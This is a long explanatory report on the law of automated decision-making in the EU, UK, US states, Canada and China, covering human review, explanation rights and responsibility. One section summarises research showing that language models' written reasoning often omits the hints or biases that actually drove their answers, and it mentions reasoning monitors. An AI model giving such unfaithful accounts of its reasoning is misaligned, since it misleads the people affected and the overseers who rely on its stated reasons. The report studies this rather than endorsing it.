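Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of an AI system to predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime, even if a human reviews the prediction. The Act's preamble gives nationality, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics. The police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime.

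In this ban, "solely" refers to the information used to make the prediction, whereas in Article 22 it refers to whether a person took part in the decision. A prediction made only from someone's address and debts would therefore still be forbidden even if an officer carefully reviewed it. A tool that also uses a defendant's record of past offences, like the American bail scores, would more likely count as high-risk than as forbidden, though the boundary is not sharp.

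Most of this supervision isn't compulsory yet. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but companies worried that the technical standards and guidance weren't ready. The EU then postponed the duties. Under the agreement described in Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării și interzice aplicațiile*, the rules for sensitive areas such as employment, education, biometrics and border control apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as lifts and toys from 2 August 2028. The postponement doesn't affect Article 22 of the GDPR, so a rejected applicant can already rely on it, but she can't yet complain that the bank's supervisor lacks the training the AI Act will require.

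### A person must close the account

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further than either law for people who work through digital platforms. A human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate their accounts or contracts. The rule protects self-employed drivers and couriers as well as employees. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

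Under this rule, Uber could not defend an automatic suspension by saying it was short, because the directive covers suspensions of any length. It also could not rely on the driver's consent or the needs of the contract, because the directive has no such exceptions. The platform must also give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks.

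The people who supervise a platform's systems need the competence, training and authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This protection addresses a problem in many review jobs, where agreeing with the software is safer for the employee.

Requiring a human decision slows the response. If a passenger reports at three in the morning that her driver is drunk, software could block him within seconds, but the directive requires a person to take that decision. A large platform can pay for a night shift, but it may be tempted to give those workers so many cases that they confirm everything. The directive doesn't specify how much thought a human decision must involve, so courts will probably have to rule on symbolic review here too.

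Ordinary employees have less protection than platform workers, who alone have an unconditional right to have a person decide on their dismissal. If a warehouse uses software to select whom to dismiss, Article 22 applies with its exceptions, and the AI Act's oversight duties will also apply from December 2027.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The draft replaced the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions with a rule that a decision with legal or similar effects may be based solely on automated processing only in the three situations already listed. It also said that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

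The first change would have made little difference, because the Court of Justice already reads the present text as forbidding what the draft would forbid by allowing such decisions "only" in three situations. The addition about contracts was more important. An applicant can now argue that the bank had no need to automate her refusal, since an officer could have read her file. Under the Commission's draft that argument would fail, and the bank could let the machine refuse her and offer an officer afterwards if she asked for one.

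Supporters can argue that the strict reading of "necessary" makes the contract exception nearly useless, because a person can almost always do the work, only more slowly. In the lending example, having officers decide all 10,000 files costs €480,000 more than dividing them between officers and the machine in the cheapest way, and it leads to 320 more errors. Some of those errors would be refusals of people the machine would have approved. Under a looser reading, the safeguards would still apply, so anyone unhappy with the result could demand human intervention.

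Human intervention on request is a limited protection because it helps only the people who complain. A bank would also lose its reason to keep enough officers to examine applications beforehand. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, opposed the change, arguing that Article 22 contains a general ban and that the Commission wanted to move away from it.

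Others objected to the procedure. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argued that some of the proposed changes to the GDPR should be dropped, and that others were policy choices that needed a full legislative proposal and a proper debate. The Commission had not prepared an impact assessment, so nobody had estimated how many decisions would pass from people to machines. Many national delegations complained about the omission, especially where changes to the GDPR could affect fundamental rights, according to a note of 1 June 2026, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679, (EU) 2018/1724, (EU) 2018/1725* (2026).

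The proposed change to Article 22 made little progress in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. The governments received a first compromise draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), in February. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the changes to the article's structure appeared to have been removed, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later described the proposal to weaken the article as "no longer present". By June the negotiators were on their third draft. Their remaining questions for the governments' ambassadors concerned trade secrets, cookies and the reporting of cyber incidents, which suggests that automated decisions were no longer a main point of dispute.

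The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, in document ST 14756/26. The Society for Computers & Law's summary, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists amendments on pseudonymised data, scientific research, excessive requests and the use of sensitive data for AI, but none on automated decisions. This fits with the earlier removal, although an omission from a summary is weaker evidence than the wording of the position itself.

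The European Parliament has been slower. In June 2026, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members then proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package's rules on the GDPR and online privacy, according to *Ranking*, by the privacy group noyb.

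Parliament had still not adopted a position by 24 November, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Negotiations with the Council can't begin until it does. The EU's heads of government had asked for an agreement by the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely. Until the two institutions agree on a change, the existing Article 22 remains in force, and so does the Court's ruling that it is a prohibition.

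## Where do the United Kingdom, the United States and other countries draw the line?

Britain kept Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the European Union, but has now replaced it. Since 5 February 2026, a British company may let a machine alone make most significant decisions about people, as long as the company offers them certain safeguards. California and Colorado have new rules that start in 2027, Canada's federal government requires more human involvement in more serious decisions, and China gives people a right to refuse automated decisions. These laws differ mainly in how much influence a machine must have before they apply, and in whether a person must review the case before the decision or only after a complaint.

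### Britain's new default

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. A decision now counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". As in EU law, the rules cover only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. But a British lender that wants software to refuse loans on its own no longer has to show that the contract requires it, that the applicant consented or that a law authorises it. Instead, it has to tell applicants about such decisions and let them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), called this a shift "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

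The old prohibition still applies to decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as information about health, race, religion or trade union membership. A machine may make such a decision alone only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data behind it, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

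The word "partly" makes this bar broad. Suppose an employer's software ranks staff by punctuality and output and dismisses those at the bottom. If the employer adds days of sick leave to the formula, the software is using health data, and the bar applies to the whole ranking, however little sick leave counts.

The Act also lets a minister change the boundary without another Act, by making regulations on which kinds of review count as meaningful human involvement. Parliament must approve these regulations.

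The intelligence services have a looser test, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. If the bank's officer never opened the overnight queue, the refusals in it would be solely automated decisions under the general rule, but not under this test, because he had the opportunity to intervene.

### What counts as meaningful

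The ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), in March. Its chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that a reviewer should assess the decision while they can still affect the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer also needs enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and should consider the data behind the decision.

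These criteria apply to each decision separately. If a bank has an officer check one refusal in ten, the other nine are still solely automated. People who design the system don't count as reviewers, because they finish their work before anyone applies for a loan. In an example from the ICO, a clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness. If the HR manager looks at the records and then decides to issue a warning, her involvement is meaningful.

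The draft leaves some automatic outcomes outside the rules. In the ICO's view, a system that merely applies a simple rule set by a person isn't making a decision of its own. For example, a shop may decide which payment cards it accepts, and its software then rejects the others. This is sensible for payment cards but could be harsh in employment. An employer might write a rule that anyone who arrives late five times in a month is dismissed. On the ICO's reasoning, the employer could argue that it made the decision when it wrote the rule, even though nobody had asked why a particular worker was late.

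The ICO, which became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, has been slow to finish its guidance on automated decisions. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the consultation closed on 29 May and that the regulator planned a final version for the summer. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a 13 November report on online advertising, still described it as forthcoming. A statutory code will follow, probably in 2027, and courts will have to take it into account.

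### The candidates marked red

British employers often think a person is making their hiring decisions when software is. For *Recruitment rewired*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. The chapter *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that, in practice, many were making solely automated decisions.

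In one case study, the software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but she starts with the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. She decides on the green candidates herself, but the software decides on the red ones, even though she clicks the button for both.

The number of applications makes this hard to avoid. Another chapter, *Key findings*, describes a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 places. A manager who spent five minutes on each would need 833 hours, more than a hundred working days. Reading only the 1,000 highest-scoring applications would take about ten days. The company bought the software to save that time, so it has little reason to spend it on people it expects to reject.

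The ICO lets employers either involve a person properly in the decision about each candidate or accept that the machine is deciding and provide the safeguards. The second option used to require one of the exceptions in Article 22, and the ICO noted that consent and contract are rarely a suitable basis for recruitment. The new Act therefore makes it easier for an employer to admit that software rejected the candidates rated red, and gives it less reason to have a manager approve those rejections without reviewing them.

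Candidates can use the safeguards only if they know about them, but most of the privacy notices the ICO read were too vague about automated decisions. Employers who didn't think their machines were deciding hadn't set up the required safeguards either, though many could build on their ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection. The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO didn't audit them or examine what happened to candidates, so its findings show that the problem exists but not how common it is. In a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, 37 per cent of 1,000 British recruitment and HR professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

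### California's three conditions

California's privacy regulations apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses that already use it for significant decisions about employment, housing, education, financial services or healthcare must comply by 1 January 2027. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), a human reviewer's involvement counts only if the reviewer understands and evaluates the output, considers the relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

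To pass this test, a reviewer must know what the score measures and have the authority to change the result. A loan officer who could approve or refuse a loan would still fail if he didn't understand the score. The test resembles Britain's, but its consequences are different. A business without a qualifying reviewer must tell people before it uses the technology and answer requests for information about it. It must usually also let them opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a qualifying person.

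Employers get further exceptions to the opt-out for some decisions about hiring, work assignments and pay. They can read the hiring exception too broadly, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that carries articles by law firms. The exception covers only the opt-out, so employers must still give notice, answer requests and assess risks. It also doesn't apply if the tool discriminates or doesn't work for its purpose.

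The same article suggests that a reviewer who always follows the system's recommendation may be rubber-stamping it or may be supervising a very accurate system. What he checked in each case would be better evidence.

### The No Robo Bosses Act

A second Californian law, SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, covers firing and discipline. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the text. An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

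The law doesn't define "primarily", as an article in the National Law Review points out. Suppose a manager gives a productivity score 40 per cent of the weight in a dismissal, her own evaluation 35 per cent and attendance 25 per cent. The score is the largest factor, but it accounts for less than half of the decision. A court could reasonably rule either way on whether the decision was based primarily on the score, and most managers couldn't state such percentages.

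The burden of proof makes this gap less useful to employers. Once someone shows in a legal proceeding that an employer used such a system to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer that keeps no record of its reasons will struggle to prove either.

Corroboration can also be a weak check, because the reviewer may use the data that produced the output as well as personnel files, work samples or interviews with witnesses. If a warehouse worker's scanner keeps losing its connection, the software will record too few items and recommend dismissal. A reviewer who checks the scanner's log will find the same low figure and corroborate the recommendation. She would learn about the fault only by talking to the worker or testing the scanner, and the law doesn't require her to do either.

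Asking a person to corroborate a decision may encourage automation bias, because she starts by looking for support for it. The law doesn't require her to form her own view first. It also sets no standard for her training, unlike the privacy regulations, which require a reviewer who understands the output. The worker does receive a written notice that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the result. The notice names someone to contact, and the worker can then ask for a description of his own data.

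Enforcement depends mostly on the state, through the labor commissioner and public prosecutors. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500, so a warehouse that unlawfully dismissed 200 people would owe $100,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, so a serious case could cost more. Another article in the National Law Review objects that workers can't sue for lost wages or emotional distress. They may be able to sue for penalties on the state's behalf under an older California law, but those penalties wouldn't replace a year's pay.

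Earlier drafts of the bill protected workers more. The summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that one version let workers sue for damages and get a copy of their last 12 months of data. It also covered "deactivation", when an app closes a worker's account. The legislature later changed "worker" to "employee" and removed deactivation from the main rules, which left gig workers out. The EU's Platform Work Directive, by contrast, gives its strongest protection to people who work through apps.

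### Colorado's wider test

Colorado's SB 26-189, which replaced the state's earlier AI Act in May 2026, applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that materially influences a consequential decision. Even with genuine and independent human review, a decision may still be covered if the machine's output had enough influence, according to Mondaq's comparison.

Suppose a loan officer weighs a risk score with the rest of an applicant's file. In Britain and under California's privacy regulations, the bank falls outside the rules on automated decisions if he does this properly. In Colorado the bank may still owe the applicant an explanation, because a low score can tip an honest officer's decision. If the refusal rate rises from 20 to 25 per cent just below the bank's cut-off, the score changes the outcome for one in twenty applicants near it. It is uncertain whether Colorado's courts would call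 that effect material.

A test based on influence gives a company less reason to hire someone to click "confirm", since having that person there doesn't remove its duties, but it also does less to reward a company that pays for careful review. Colorado requires fairly little of companies. Within 30 days of a covered decision that goes against someone, the company must describe the technology's role in plain language. According to Legal 500, the person can ask to see and correct personal data, and to have meaningful human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable". A bank could argue that an officer's time costs too much for a $300 loan, but an employer would find it harder to argue that about someone's job.

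The federal government is trying to limit state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and in April 2026 the department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's original act. On 27 April the court approved an agreed order that temporarily stops the state's attorney general from enforcing either the original act or its replacement.

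Colorado's attorney general can't pursue violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a request for an injunction. The company or group that sued has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final regulations to make that request. If Colorado adopted its regulations on 15 December 2026 and the court ruled on 1 March 2027, the attorney general couldn't pursue violations that occurred up to 15 March. The statute would still apply from 1 January 2027, because the order doesn't invalidate it.

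Connecticut has chosen a similar test for employment decisions. Under its Public Act 26-15, whose requirements start in 2027, a decision can be covered if the machine's output was a substantial factor in it, even if a person also reviewed the case.

### Canada's levels and China's right to refuse

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since 2019, binds federal departments but not private companies. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. The levels range from I, for decisions with little effect that are easy to reverse, to IV, for decisions with very serious and irreversible effects. The system may decide without a person's direct involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

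Like the expected-cost rule, the directive accounts for how serious and reversible an error is, but it sends the most serious cases to a person even if the software makes fewer mistakes. It also relies on departments to assess their own systems, and a department that wants to save staff time has a reason to answer the questionnaire optimistically.

Under Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests, and can refuse to let the organisation decide by automated means alone. A company therefore has to involve a person only when someone refuses, which is close to the reading of the GDPR's Article 22 that the EU's Court of Justice rejected. Article 24 also requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and prohibits unreasonable differences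 in price, whether or not anyone refuses.

### One dismissal under five rules

Suppose software in a warehouse measures how many items each worker scans, and dismisses the ten slowest by email. No manager looks at their files, and the software uses no health data or other sensitive information. For Canada, suppose the warehouse belongs to a federal department. All the dates have passed and no court order blocks enforcement. Employment law may give a dismissed worker other remedies, but the automated-decision rules would treat him like this:

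| Rules | Is it covered? | May the machine decide? | What must the reviewer do? | What can he demand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes, with safeguards | Intervene if he asks | Information, a chance to put his case, human intervention and a way to contest the dismissal |
| California's privacy regulations | Yes, if the privacy act covers the employer | Yes, unless he has a right to opt out and uses it | On appeal, understand the output, consider relevant information and have power to change the result | Notice beforehand, information, and an opt-out or a human appeal |
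| California's SB 947 | Yes | No | Corroborate the output, or discard it | Written notice if the employer relied primarily on the system, and a description of his data |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Probably | Yes | Reconsider the case if he asks, where commercially reasonable | A plain account of the machine's role, access to data, correction and human review |
| Canada's federal directive | Yes | Not at level III or IV, where a dismissal would probably fall | Make the final decision | An explanation and information about how to challenge the decision |

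It is uncertain whether Colorado's employment provisions cover existing employees as well as hiring. Some commentators read them as covering only hiring, but Mondaq's comparison says they more likely cover both.

Suppose the employer adds a manager who confirms all ten dismissals in five minutes without opening a file. The answers stay the same in Britain and under California's privacy regulations, because her involvement isn't meaningful, and in Colorado, because the test there is what the software contributed. Under SB 947, the employer could argue that it no longer relied solely on the software, but it would have to prove that she corroborated each result. A Canadian department could claim that a person had made the final decision, and someone would have to examine what she did to show that her approval was only a formality.

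Suppose instead that the manager does the job properly. She talks to each worker, checks the scanners, reads the evaluations and still dismisses eight of the ten. Colorado's rules might still apply to those eight, because the software picked them out. In Britain, their dismissals would no longer be solely automated, so they would lose the right under the data protection rules to contest them. A worker dismissed by the software alone would keep that right. The eight would already have had the hearing that the right is meant to secure.

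## How do privacy and explanation rules limit what a machine may decide?

Privacy law can keep a decision with people even where no rule requires a person to make it. If the law bars a bank from using data its machine needs, the machine makes more mistakes, and the bank has less reason to let it decide. EU law does not let a machine decide alone if nobody can explain its decisions to the applicants, however accurate they are.

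In the lending example, the machine erred in 15 per cent of the hard files and the officers in 8 per cent. The officers had to be more than two points better to justify the cost of their time. Suppose the machine's error rate would fall to 9 per cent if it could read applicants' card payments. The officers' lead would shrink to one point, so a bank that looked only at costs would give the hard files to the machine. If the bank is not allowed to use the payments, the officers keep those files.

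### Data the bank may not use

Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. More data often makes a model slightly more accurate, but that gain can be too small to make the data necessary. A bank that wants two years of card payments would have to explain why income, debts and repayment history aren't enough. To measure how much the payments improve the model, the bank has to use some customers' payments, but it could start with a small group who agree to the test.

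Card payments can also reveal an illness, a religion or membership of a trade union, all of which the GDPR treats as sensitive data. Article 22 bars solely automated decisions based on such data unless the person has given explicit consent or a law permits its use for reasons of substantial public interest. A bank that relies on the contract exception therefore has to keep sensitive data out of the decision. The EU's new consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, is stricter because it bars lenders from using sensitive data or information from social networks to assess whether someone can repay, even when a person makes the assessment.

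Leaving sensitive data out makes discrimination harder to detect. Suppose a bank's model has no data on applicants' ethnicity but refuses 30 per cent of those from one district and 10 per cent of those from another. If four-fifths of a minority live in the first district and four-fifths of everyone else in the second, the model refuses 26 per cent of the minority and 14 per cent of the others. The bank can't see this gap unless it knows who belongs to the minority.

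Regulators still expect organisations to look for discrimination. The Dutch regulator that fined Uber, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), told the country's tax authority that if it uses automated risk selection without a specific law, it must, among other things, first investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination, and then keep checking for it. The AI Act eases the conflict between privacy rules and bias checks by letting developers process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias in high-risk systems, as long as they restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. American lenders have a similar problem on loans other than mortgages, because federal rules generally stop them from asking about an applicant's race unless they are testing their own compliance.

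### A phone contract for €10 a month

The GDPR's preamble mentions a right to an explanation, but its articles require only "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the two meant the same thing. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) by recognising a genuine right to an explanation.

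An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, found her not creditworthy. When she asked the agency how it had assessed her, it said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. She complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its method, and the agency challenged the order in court. The court ruled in 2019 that the explanation was inadequate, but the Vienna authorities refused to enforce the ruling, so she went to another court herself. An expert whom that court appointed said the agency should disclose its formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

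The Court of Justice instead held that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", clearly and briefly enough for the woman to understand which of her data it had used and to contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard, but the complexity of the system did not excuse the agency from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The agency also had to account for the difference between the score it sent her and the one that lost her the contract.

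Dun & Bradstreet had claimed that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret, but the Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A company has to give the information it considers secret to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A bank that buys its model from a vendor should therefore make sure that the vendor would show it to a judge.

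### One refused loan, three explanations

Suppose the woman who wants to borrow €15,000 earns €30,000 a year, owes €12,000 and started her job a year ago. The bank's software gives one point for each €1,000 of income, takes one off for each €1,000 of debt, and adds two for each year in the job. She gets 20 points and needs 24.

The bank could tell her which factors mattered most. If the average successful applicant earns €38,000, owes €8,000 and has been in the job for four years, their score is 38 points. The woman scores 18 points fewer, losing 8 on income, 6 on time in the job and 4 on debts. SHAP, a widely used technique, compares an applicant with an average in much the same way. In more complicated models, it averages each factor's effect over many combinations of the others. But the answer depends on whom she is compared with. Someone who earns €32,000, owes €10,000 and has also been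 in the job for a year would just pass, and time in the job explains none of the difference between that applicant and the woman.

The bank could instead give a counterfactual, a change that would have reversed the decision, such as €4,000 more in income. This is more useful to someone who wants to apply again, but €4,000 less debt or two more years in the job would also have been enough, and the bank can choose the least embarrassing of these true answers. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a Finnish man who asked why a lender had automatically refused him. He learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. A lender in that position might truthfully mention only a higher income, so it matters that the Court also requires companies to say which data they used.

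Counterfactuals can also mislead when a model is irregular. With the three-part score, any income above €34,000 would have been enough. A more complicated model might accept her at €34,000 but refuse her at €36,000, so she could earn more than the figure in the bank's letter and still be refused again.

The third possibility is that a language model reads her file, refuses the loan and writes, "The applicant's employment history is too short for a loan of this size." This explanation is the easiest to read, and the fact it mentions is true. But nobody has calculated how much that fact affected the decision or tested whether changing it would change the result. The same model generated the explanation, and something else in the file may have caused the refusal.

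### What models leave out

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether the reasoning it wrote before answering mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

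In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks had language models screen job applications that differed in the candidate's apparent race or gender. When the instructions included realistic details about the employer and told the model to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this bias, so an employer could not have found it by reading the reasons, but could have found it by changing the names and running the applications again.

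These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Written reasoning can still help with oversight. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., OpenAI, 2025) reports that monitors with access to a model's reasoning catch misbehaviour more effectively than those that see only its actions and answers. That helps a company that supervises thousands of decisions and can tolerate some misses. But an applicant who has been refused sees only her own case, and she can't tell whether the reason in her letter is reliable.

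### The Dutch draft

On 21 April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) published draft guidance on explaining automated decisions. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes the two explanations that organisations would owe. Everyone would get a general explanation, usually before the decision, of the kinds of data involved and how much each counts. Anyone who asked would also get a specific explanation, with their own data, the weight of each factor in their case and any intermediate scores. PPC Land reports that the organisation would normally have a month to reply. The AP advises against writing "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1" and prefers a plain statement that the amount requested mattered most.

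The draft ranks models by how easy they are to explain. The bank's three-part score would sit at the easy end, alongside small decision trees. Larger models may need SHAP, counterfactuals or similar techniques. Even then the organisation may have to add information, because a study the AP cites found that none of these techniques yet explains a decision fully enough for the person affected to check it. At the other end are opaque models, in which many factors interact in ways that no current technique can recover, and the AP sees no adequate way to explain their decisions. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) gives large neural networks as an example and concludes that organisations using such models are unlikely to meet their duty to explain.

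Language models are large neural networks, and the AP doesn't accept the explanations they generate for their own answers. A model might output that the square root of 9 is 3 because 3 times 3 is 9, which justifies the answer but doesn't show how the model reached it. Under the draft, a bank would therefore find it very hard to justify letting a language model refuse loans alone. It could probably still use one for part of the work, such as copying figures from an applicant's payslips into the three-part score. If the bank had checked those figures, it could use the score to explain a refusal.

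The courts may be less demanding than the AP. The draft is one national regulator's interpretation of the GDPR, so judges don't have to follow it. The Court of Justice left open the possibility that a counterfactual could be enough for a credit profile, and a bank can produce one for any model by changing the applicant's income and running the model again. The consultation on the draft closed on 26 May. The AP said in its notice for *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, a workshop at the CPDP privacy conference, that the guidance would appear later in the year.

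A right to an explanation also helps only people who know they can ask for one. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents by the Dutch data protection authority (AP), nearly two in five didn't know about their right to human intervention in automated decisions. The AP also checked a sample of debt collectors and saw a real chance that some were unknowingly making fully automated decisions that the law forbids, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus*.

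### American refusal letters

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must normally notify the applicant within 30 days. It must either give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying only that she fell short of the required score isn't enough. The official commentary advises against giving more than four reasons, so these notices usually resemble the main-factor explanation, without the weights. The lender doesn't have to tell her what would have changed the result.

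The duty to give specific reasons is the same whether an officer or a machine refused the loan, so a lender can't avoid it by having someone sign the machine's refusals. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in 2022 that there was no exception for complex algorithms, so a lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving those reasons. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty is set by statute, which only Congress can change. Applicants can sue under the statute themselves if the bureau does little to enforce it.

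### People's reasons

People also give unreliable reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason. A loan officer may believe that he refused an applicant because of her debts when her accent influenced him more. Accepting his explanation but rejecting a language model's can look like a double standard if EU law does so.

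EU law requires more explanation when a machine decides than when a person does. The right recognised in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* covers automated decisions, and the GDPR gives an applicant no equivalent right when an officer has genuinely decided. Other EU rules narrow the difference. The new consumer credit directive lets the applicant ask for an explanation whenever the lender's assessment involves automated processing, even if an officer made the decision. The AI Act adds a right to learn what part a high-risk system played in a decision, though she probably can't use it before the postponed rules start in December 2027.

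One argument for the stricter standard is scale. A model's prejudice affects everyone who applies, not only the people one officer deals with. Colleagues or a court can also question an officer. But a bank can test a model much more thoroughly than an officer. It can change one fact in a file, leave everything else the same and run the model a thousand times, whereas an officer can't judge afresh a file he has already seen. This is a good reason to accept tests of a model's behaviour as part of an explanation, even when nobody can follow its internal calculations. It isn't a reason to accept the model's own account of its decision, because tests are needed to check whether that account is true.

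The difference in EU law could lead a bank to keep an opaque model and have an officer supply the reasons, but the officer may not be able to explain the model's score. *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), the AP's summary of an earlier consultation, reports respondents' comment that some algorithms, such as those that look for complex patterns in data, are hard to explain to people at all. An officer who can't tell why a score is low can ignore it and judge the file himself, which takes time. If he follows the score instead, he may be drawing strongly on it in the sense of the SCHUFA ruling, and the bank again has to explain an automated decision.

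## Who answers for a decision that a machine made?

An officer who signs refusals he can't explain may still get the blame when one is wrong. Answering for a decision can mean explaining it, correcting it, paying for the harm or accepting punishment. These duties usually fall to the person or his employer when a person decides alone, but when a machine decides, they can be split among different people, and some may fall to nobody.

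### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can leave nobody responsible for what they do. He started from the common view that people answer only for what they can control, and that control requires some ability to predict what will happen. The operator of an ordinary machine has that ability. If a lift falls because nobody replaced a worn cable, the company that maintains it could have predicted the fall. But a machine that learns from experience changes its own behaviour, so in principle neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that neither can be morally responsible or liable for the result. He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, and so expected society to face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

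The usual reply is that someone chose to let the machine decide. Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that legal duties should follow from an organisation's choice to let a system act without prior human review. The overall consequences of that choice are predictable even if individual results aren't. The lender in the earlier example can't know which of its 8,000 easy files the machine will get wrong, but it can expect about 160 errors, and it accepts them in return for lower costs. The law also often makes people pay for harm they couldn't foresee. An employer usually has to compensate anyone an employee injures through carelessness at work, even if it chose and trained that employee well.

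This reply works better for compensation than for blame. Suppose the lender tests its machine for a year, and the machine then fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. The lender should still compensate the applicants, but it would be unfair to call the manager who approved the machine negligent. Matthias's gap remains in such cases, but it concerns only blame, so it is narrower than he claimed.

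### The person nearest the machine

Organisations can also blame the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the machine and the company behind it.

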